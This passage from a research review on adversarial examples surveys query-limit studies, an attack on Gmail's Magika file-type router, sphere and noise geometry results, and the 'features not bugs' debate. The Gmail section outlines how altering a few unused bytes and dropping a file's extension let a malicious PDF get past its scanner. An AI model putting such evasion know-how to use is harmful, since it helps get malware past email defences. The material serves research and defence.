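The remaining participants did not answer. Most of the published attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any company had set a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Fooling the digit classifier with random lines would usually have taken few enough queries to stay within even the strictest limit. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters, with medians of 10,000 queries or more, would have worked mainly where there was no limit.

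White-box attacks matter more than the figure of 4.1% suggests, because an attacker can build a copy of a hidden classifier, find inputs that fool the copy, and use them against the original. Biggio and colleagues did this with PDF detectors. This kind of transfer is also a natural attack when outsiders can submit inputs but not see the outputs, a situation that 7.4% of the survey's participants reported. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on transfer.

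The answers are self-reported and cover only the channels participants knew about. The sample leaned towards Europe and North America, and a quarter of participants left at least one of the main access questions blank. Participants who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access than the others, so companies don't seem to have restricted access out of fear of these attacks. A company that now allows few queries could easily remove that limit for an unrelated reason, and Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on it.

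### A file-type classifier in Gmail

Gmail provides the best-documented case so far in which a gradient calculation would have given criminals something they want. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examined how Google checks email attachments for malware. Most of the authors worked at Google, and the Gmail team had approved the tests.

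Gmail scans attachments in stages because running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. A fast check first looks for known malware. If it finds none, a router identifies the attachment's file type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. The router includes Magika, a neural network that identifies file types from 1,536 of a file's bytes. Google adopted Magika because it was better than the older rules at identifying natural files, and the improvement allowed 11% more files to reach specialised scanners for malicious documents.

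Magika identifies a file's type but does not decide whether the file is dangerous, and mistaking a harmless PDF for a program usually does no damage. But if it mislabels a malicious PDF, the file goes to a scanner that is not designed to detect the threat. An attacker who can cause that error doesn't have to defeat the PDF scanner, which is normally much harder. Magika's developers had said that they did not design it to resist attack and that they looked forward to seeing adversarial examples, but Gmail came to depend on its robustness for some types of file.

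Google had also published the Magika network, and the version in Gmail used the same weights. Outsiders therefore had white-box access to part of a major security system, which the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests is rare. Nasr and colleagues tested seven common file formats and altered only bytes that a file can work without. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of bytes, they succeeded every time.

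To test the whole system, the researchers prepared one malicious PDF and sent it to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. Gmail also uses a file's name to choose a scanner, so they had to send the PDF without its usual extension, and some recipients' computers would not know how to open such a file. The 90% figure applies to Magika alone, because one delivered file does not show how often the full attack would work.

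The obvious defence, retraining the network and keeping the new weights secret, gave only limited protection. With 10 bytes changed, examples made for one network fooled a separately trained one only 35% of the time. But when the researchers trained several networks of their own and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the attack regained most of its success rate.

Adversarial training helped against changes no larger than those used in training, but larger ones still succeeded nearly every time. Training against changes of 10 bytes also lowered accuracy on natural files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. By Goodfellow's rule, a loss of 2 points is serious for an email service, because even if the training had stopped every attack, attacks would have to make up about 2% of all files before it reduced total errors. If misrouting a malicious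 file is 100 times as harmful as misrouting a natural one, that share falls to about 0.02%. Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence, and pointed out that even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of users.

The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds, because more scrambling would leave the network too little structure to learn from. The method is public and only the key has to stay secret, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle. The researchers then simulated a well-equipped attacker who knows the method but not the key and trains 512 networks with other keys. By changing 50 bytes, this attacker succeeded only 20% of the time. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file and had little effect on accuracy.

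The defence does not protect against an attacker who obtains the key, or one who can test a very large number of files on Gmail. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make the router hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, not to eliminate its errors. This is close to what Apruzzese and colleagues had recommended. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers are of this kind.

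The usual objection, that attackers have an easier way, is much weaker in the case of the Gmail study. Getting malware past a specialised scanner normally means disguising what the program does, which is laborious, whereas misleading the router took standard published methods and a public copy of the network. The motive is also clear, since criminals already send malicious attachments in enormous numbers. However, the study does not document a crime, and Nasr and colleagues agree that real attackers have very rarely used gradients to cause harm.

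The case gives less support to studying small changes in particular. A malware author has no reason to stop at 13 bytes, because nobody compares the file with an original, and a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as harmful if it still runs. Nasr and colleagues make this point themselves and count bytes mainly to compare defences. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, the sender of a malicious PDF belongs in the same category as a spammer, who can submit any input that achieves their goal.

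## Whether constructed failures are ordinary errors, 2018 to 2019

Malware authors don't need to keep their changes small, but testing a classifier on small changes may still help show how reliable it is. Classifiers get some grainy pictures taken in poor light wrong. If attacks only find the kinds of errors that noise, blur and bad weather also sometimes cause, adversarial examples matter even where nobody attacks. Researchers first tested this idea on artificial data, where they could calculate almost everything.

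### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task with no ambiguous inputs. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier exists because a point's distance from the centre determines which sphere it is on.

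"Adversarial Spheres" (2018) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, using 50 million points. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points, so its error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. A search for errors then started from random points and followed the gradient towards higher loss, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the start, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Every error was a valid input with an unchanged label, so these failures can't be due to the attacker leaving the region that natural inputs occupy.

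In the later paper on attackers' motives, Gilmer and colleagues say that an adversary could reliably find errors on this task even when the test error was below 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. A sample of 20 million points cannot establish a rate that low, but a second network was simple enough to analyse by formula. After a rotation of the input, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "inner sphere" if the sum is below 1. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network makes no errors if every α lies between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over many coordinates, so values that are too high and too low largely cancel, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. But an attacker can choose a point on the inner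 sphere that has all its length in one coordinate. If the α for that coordinate is 1.1, the sum is 1.1 and the answer is wrong.

With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution. In another run, the researchers started it from a perfect solution and kept training. The average loss fell but the worst loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and in this run it did so by moving the network away from perfect accuracy.

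### How a few errors can be close to everything

Any single coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is small. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n = 500. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to any equator you care to draw. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the sphere. To keep the errors as far as possible from the other points, we would gather them in a single cap around one pole, but even that cap has to reach almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues use this to show that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

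Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With μ = 1% and n = 500, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000, to about 1.6 in a million.

The limit applies to every classifier. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, one of them with 29 million parameters, and found errors at close to the greatest distance the limit allows. On this task, the networks were about as robust as their test error permitted, so making them much more robust required reducing that error.

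Similar results hold for some other artificial data. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) shows that when inputs are n random bits, an attacker can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 99% by changing at most 3.04√n bits. With 10,000 bits, that is about 3% of the input.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, however, and Gilmer and colleagues found that their theorem does not explain failures on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the handwritten digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with a test error of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be much more robust than this network without being more accurate.

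*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* used photographs at several resolutions to test the assumption that data is evenly spread. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space of possible images, the opposite of what most such theorems assume, yet attacks still became easier. The study leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

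### From noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made many copies of a single image, each with random noise added. They knew the distribution of these copies exactly, so they did not need to know how photographs are distributed.

Suppose the classifier labels the original image correctly, and that the boundary with the wrong label is flat and lies at a distance d. Let v be the direction straight towards the boundary, with length 1. The noise z adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when the part of z that points along v is greater than d. That part, v·z, is a weighted sum of normal variables whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is also normal with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the classifier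 gets wrong is therefore

μ = P(v·z > d) = 1 − Φ(d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The number of pixel values, n, does not appear in the formula. It does affect the length of the noise, which is typically about σ√n:

| Number of values in the input | Distance to the nearest error | Typical length of the noise | Ratio |
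|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 150,528 (colour image, 224 by 224 pixels) | 0.23 | 39 | 167 |

For the largest image, an error rate of 1% under noise of length 39 implies that there is an error at a distance of only 0.23 from the original image, which is 167 times closer than the noisy images are. A change of that length would move each pixel value by about 0.15 of a brightness level out of 255 if it were spread evenly. The distance is so much shorter because an attacker uses only the direction that affects the classifier, whereas almost all of the noise points in directions that don't.

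### How well trained networks fit

The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then looked for the nearest error with a multi-step attack. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

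When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. So a prediction based on one wrong label can miss a much closer error with another label.

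One version of the result, which follows from a theorem about normal distributions called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, does not require a flat boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies, below one half, are errors, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, however the errors are arranged. For example, if a classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This does not guarantee an error that close to the clean original. All five networks that Ford and colleagues measured came close to the limit for noisy copies.

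Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples so close to ordinary images are unsurprising, given how many errors networks make in noise. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence also report its accuracy under other disturbances, for example on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. Counting errors in noise is much easier than searching for the worst permitted change, and it could have exposed several failed defences early. For instance, random resizing and padding, a defence that Athalye and colleagues later defeated completely, did not improve accuracy in noise.

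Ford and colleagues also came across a failure that involved no attacker. An ImageNet network they had trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on photographs with very strong added noise, but 10% accurate on the published copies of the same noisy photographs, which were JPEG files. People can hardly see the effect of the compression.

### Errors that noise would not find

The formula lets us infer errors near an image from errors in noise. The reverse inference is less safe, because a classifier can have errors that are very close to an image but that noise almost never hits. Goodfellow's objection to measuring risk by volume applies here, because errors that take up no volume can still be easy for an attacker to find. The sphere experiment supports him, since the search found errors even when the error rate was 10⁻²⁰.

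Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how often random noise causes errors on images where attacks succeed. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and a gradient attack made a typical network misclassify 90% of test images. For each of those images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as long as the smallest successful attack. At least one random change caused an error in only 2.6% of the images. With changes up to ten times as long, this rose to 41%. On ResNet50, an ImageNet network, the attack succeeded for 94% of images, but random changes up to ten times as long caused errors in only 2.5% of those.

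They also proved a limit for a flat boundary. If the nearest error is at a distance ε and the random change is drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of an error is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and δ = 5ε, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. So for the 2.6% of images on which random changes succeeded, either the boundary nearby was not flat or the attack had missed a much closer error.

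The two studies rely on the same geometry and do not contradict each other. Noise reveals nearby errors if it is strong enough. In the example with 150,528 values, the noise is 167 times as long as the distance to the nearest error, and weaker noise would almost never produce an error. So an adversarial example can belong to the same region of errors as a mistake in heavy noise and still be irrelevant to a camera that never produces heavy noise. Whether it matters without an attacker depends on which disturbances the classifier will encounter.

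The studies disagree about training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. Even in the first study, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images still made errors on new ones, with 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images.

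### Whether robustness carries over

If constructed and natural failures had a single cause, a defence against one should help against the other. Ford and colleagues found that it often does. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy and blurred images, and on the average of all the corruptions. But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was only 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy was similarly reduced in fog. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was another exception, because it resisted small constructed changes but did no better in noise.

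In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) varied how strongly individual units in a network responded to one class more than to others, and found that this changed average-case and worst-case robustness in opposite directions. Making the units less selective raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17% in one network, but made it easier to attack. Making them more selective had roughly the reverse effect.

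Adversarial training can also make a classifier rely more on misleading clues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a simple linear model. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by their shape but could also use the grass behind them. If it uses only the shape, an attacker who can make a limited total amount of change can apply all of it to the shape. If it also uses the grass, the attacker has to divide the change between the two, so adversarial training increases the classifier's reliance on the grass. The classifier then does worse on a cow on a beach. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change the grass without changing the shape any less, and the effect appears only when the misleading feature varies on a larger scale than the real one. In tests on five image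 datasets, twenty adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

Robustness to small changes is one kind of robustness among many, and a network can gain it by replacing one set of fragile clues with another. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that testing with attacks would be enough if the attacker's permitted changes included everything that could happen naturally, because accuracy under the worst of them would then be a lower bound on accuracy under all of them. But limits on pixel values don't define such a set, and nobody can write down one that covers new camera angles, unfamiliar rooms and different breeds of dog.

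The largest direct test is by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who examined 204 ImageNet models. Their natural shifts used unmodified photographs, such as ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the standard ImageNet test set with new photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. More accurate models generally do better on new photographs too, so the researchers first worked out what accuracy to expect. If β(a) is the usual accuracy on the new photographs for an ordinary model with accuracy a on the standard test set, then a model's "effective robustness" is

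ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard test set)

For example, if ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% of the new photographs right, a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 70% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 2 points. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness had almost no correlation (−0.05) with robustness to small-perturbation attacks, so a model's resistance to attacks was little help in predicting whether it would do better than expected on new photographs. The correlation with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur was 0.24.

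Some natural changes resemble an attack. Taori and colleagues tested models on the worst frame from a set of neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to a person. Adversarially trained models exceeded their expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But most had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they still did worse than similar models without the training, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. On ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions such as paintings and sculptures, one adversarially trained model exceeded its expected accuracy by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

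Later comparisons are also mixed. *RobustBench* (2020) reports that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also have higher robust accuracy on shifted versions of it. This shows that resistance to attacks carries over to the shifted images, but not whether it improves accuracy on them when there is no attack. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tests 55 ImageNet models and finds a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models of the same design. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial changes can improve robustness to distribution shift in specific conditions.

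In Taori and colleagues' tests, only training on larger and more varied image collections helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help every model. The gains were small. The largest on ImageNetV2 came from a model trained with 300 million extra images, whose accuracy dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

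## Predictive patterns that people cannot see, 2019 to 2023

Most early explanations of adversarial examples attributed them to a defect in learning, such as too much linearity, overfitting, or arbitrary behavior in directions where the training data never vary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a network can also fail because it has learned patterns that help predict the correct label but that people can't see. For example, photographs of cats may share faint patterns that photographs of dogs lack. If a network uses those patterns, a change too small for people to notice can replace a cat's pattern with a dog's and change the network's answer.

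### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in this framework, is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

This means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the same holds after the worst permitted change:

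E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds of feature. The feature that matches the label 95% of the time has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and an attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features, after scaling, has a usefulness of about 0.95, but the same attack lowers it to −0.95.

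Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label. It does not favor robust features, or features people recognize, such as a tail or ears, over other equally predictive patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a task in which each class forms a normally distributed cloud of points. If feature i averages μ_i in one class and −μ_i in the other, with variance σ_i² around those averages, and the features vary independently, the best linear classifier gives it the weight

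μ_i / σ_i²

In an invented example, the first feature has μ = 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has μ = 0.1 and a variance of 0.001. The weights are then 1 and 100, which gives the same fragile rule, sign(x₁ + 100x₂), that illustrated Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. The second feature carried no information in that illustration, but here it is a better predictor than the first. The classifier is right 99.95% of the time, compared with 84% for the first feature alone, but an attacker can fool it on a typical point with a change of about 0.11.

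In this task, adversarial training has roughly the same effect as increasing every feature's variance. Adding 0.1 to both variances, for example, changes the weights to about 0.9 and 1. The attacker then needs to change a typical point by about 0.75, and accuracy falls to 87%.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they recorded the features in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, which are the numbers the network adds up to reach its answer. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen training image until that layer gave nearly the same numbers, and they assigned the result the first image's label. Any feature the network ignored would come mostly from the randomly chosen image, so it would no longer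 predict the label.

They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. The table measures a change by the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Training images and method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under changes of up to 0.25 | Accuracy under changes of up to 0.5 |
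|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The new network was trained without attacks, yet it resisted many of them. This suggests that a network's fragility depends on its training images as well as its training method. The new network was still much less robust than the one that supplied the features. One reason is that ordinary test images differ from rebuilt ones. Under changes of up to 0.25, the new network was 62.5% accurate on rebuilt test images and 48.3% accurate on ordinary ones.

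Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. Accuracy under changes of up to 0.5 was about 19% when they randomly flipped and cropped the rebuilt images during training, as is usual, and 8% when they did not. Networks that learned from rebuilt images without labels had hardly any robustness. The benefit of rebuilding the images therefore depends on the training method.

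### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment is the more surprising one. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns every bird into a "cat", every cat into a "deer" and so on.
3. Alter the image by at most 0.5, until the network gives it the new class.
4. Label the altered image with the new class, train a second network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

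A person who looked through the training set would see thousands of ordinary birds labelled "cat". Under the fixed rule every label looks wrong, and under the random one about nine in ten do. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on nine groups of animals from ImageNet:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
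| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, the second network labelled 43.7% of ordinary images correctly, so the small change that turned a bird into a "cat" must have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain. These results are hard to explain if the alterations exploit only accidents of the first network. The second network might learn to associate such an accident with "cat", but this would not help on the test set, because ordinary photographs of cats would not contain it. Under the fixed rule, it should do even worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Apart from the accidents, it could learn from the images only that things that look like birds are called "cat", and it would then get every real bird wrong.

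The second network could have learned from the visible birds or from the faint alterations, and it relied more on the alterations. Only 16.2% of its answers on ordinary test images followed the fixed rule. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change when an image is slightly altered, the second network relied more on the visible birds. It then gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and followed the fixed rule on 65.5%.

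This would also explain transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to find the same faint patterns, so altering one of those patterns will fool many of the networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Failures that carry no pattern

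In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, together with a reply from its authors. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples without any useful pattern. The method looks for a change that fools one network, f, while ten others, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, still give the correct label. Each step of the attack lowers

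L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y)

where L is the loss, x′ the altered image, t the wrong label the attacker wants and y the correct one. The second term discourages the attack from using patterns that the other networks have also learned.

With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the new attack fooled its target network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on images from the standard attack labelled 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on images from the new attack labelled 2.5% correctly and followed the fixed rule on 75.9%.

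Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no faint patterns to exploit. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Pixel changes of 0.01 were then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

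In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They claimed that fixing defects in learning would not be enough, because even a network without those defects would still have some failures. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer or teach a second network anything useful, which is what their account of transfer predicts.

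The reply is fair, but Nakkiran's result limits what the paper can explain. A white-box attacker can use either kind of failure, so a developer who stopped a network from using non-robust features would still have the other kind of failure to remove. An attacker who can't see inside the network depends much more on those features, because failures peculiar to one model seldom work on another.

### Leaks from the first network

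Other comments questioned whether the second network had learned from faint patterns. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any images. Wallace trained a CIFAR-10 network for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on test images, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. Wallace then threw away every image the network had labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the remaining 18,768 mislabelled images was 49.7% accurate on the ordinary test set.

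In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, and that the second network partly reconstructs it. If so, the second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues would be another case of copying a network by training on its mistakes.

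Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this description. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a new network can learn that association from the mistake. But the association helps on the test set only because green predicts frogs there. Nakkiran's experiment supports their argument. Its labels also agreed with the first network's answers, but the second network learned almost nothing useful. So the result depends on which patterns the images contain, not just on copying a network's answers.

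Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a more specific problem with the random labels. Visible features start out unrelated to random labels, but even a small alteration can create a weak relation. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set, so robust features could account for a substantial part of the 63.3% in the original experiment. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The original experiment's 43.7% with the fixed rule is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than its 63.3% with random labels.

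The definition of these features has a weakness too. For a linear feature f(x) = a·x, scaled to have a variance of 1, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × sensitivity

where ε is the size of the permitted change and sensitivity is how much f can change per unit of it. Blending a useful, robust feature with a useless, very sensitive one gives a combination that is still useful but that an attacker can reverse. It counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although everything useful in it is robust. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for a related reason, because every set of data has features that meet it.

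The fixed-rule experiment avoids this weakness. An attacker facing the blended feature would change only its useless part. The useful part would still indicate "bird" on an image labelled "cat", so the second network would learn the wrong rule and fail on ordinary images. Goh agrees that the experiment distinguishes the two cases, but considers finding a definition that does so an open problem.

### Do the patterns help other ways of learning?

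All these experiments used networks trained to predict labels. Li and colleagues argued that a feature can help with that task while carrying little information about the image. If someone stamped a small meaningless mark on every training picture of a cat, the mark would predict the label perfectly. They proposed that a really useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

They made images that kept only the features of an ordinary network, as in the control for the first experiment, and trained networks on them by four methods. One learned from labels as usual. The other three used no labels at first. One learned to recognise two distorted versions of the same image as a pair, one learned to fill in hidden patches, and one learned to remove added noise. Li and colleagues then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and tested it on ordinary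 images. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved after training on the original images, and reported the worst of the four ratios:

| Features kept in the training images | Worst ratio, CIFAR-10 | Worst ratio, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Those of a robust network | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Those of an ordinary network | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Non-robust features from the other methods didn't carry over well either. On images built from the features of a network that learned by pairing, training by pairing reached 60% accuracy, while training with labels reached 19%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between ways of learning, even when the networks had the same design, though they transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way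 of learning.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Nothing in training without labels leads a network to pick out a faint pattern in an image full of visible detail, and the distortions used in pairing may destroy the pattern. A pattern can therefore be present in real photographs and still be hard to learn this way. The finding also does not overturn the fixed-rule result, because the second network in that experiment did well on unaltered photographs. But it is evidence against the view that non-robust features are general knowledge about cats and birds that people lack.

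### What people see in these images

People might respond to some of the same patterns in photographs that networks do. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They showed 38 people altered photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each, then a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Viewers had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers designed each change to fool ten networks at once, and put a layer in front of each network to imitate the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. The changes were large enough to notice, at 32 brightness levels out of 255.

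Altered images might be harder to recognise just because they are less clear, so the researchers added a control in which they turned the change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The counts show how many viewers were less accurate on the altered images:

| Choice | Viewers | Less accurate than on the originals | Less accurate than with the change upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
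| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, neither answer was right. Viewers might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups, viewers chose the class the alteration favoured significantly more often than half the time.

With unlimited time, people generally still gave these images their original labels. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct a first impression by feeding signals back to earlier stages of vision, which the networks they tested could not do. They add that even with unlimited time, people might be just as vulnerable to other changes that attacks on networks do not find. Veerabadran and colleagues later found that far smaller changes had a much weaker influence on people. So people and networks share some of the features involved. But changes of 32 levels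 visibly alter edges and textures, so their effect on people does not show that people can detect the faintest patterns that networks use.

Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which labels a machine had given to meaningless images. In their best-known result, 200 people chose between the machine's label and one drawn at random from 47 others, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. The task was harder when the alternative was the label the machine ranked second, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob, but 91% of people still picked the top-ranked label more often than not. When people saw all 48 labels at once, the machine's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected from random choice.

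The researchers also tested images that looked like television static. People saw eight of them together and had to pick the one that a machine had labeled, for example, a "robin". For every label, they picked the right image more than one time in eight, the rate expected from guessing. In another experiment, people saw altered handwritten digits and had to say which other digit the machine had classified each one as, and 89% of them did better than chance.

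People can guess a network's labels better than chance and still be wrong most of the time, and Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks almost disappeared when every alternative label was plausible. The images also contained more visible clues than a standard small-perturbation example. Some of the static images had a small object near the centre, and some of the digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed. These studies therefore show that people can make sense of some of a network's strange answers, mostly when the image contains visible clues.

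### Real property, artefact or noise

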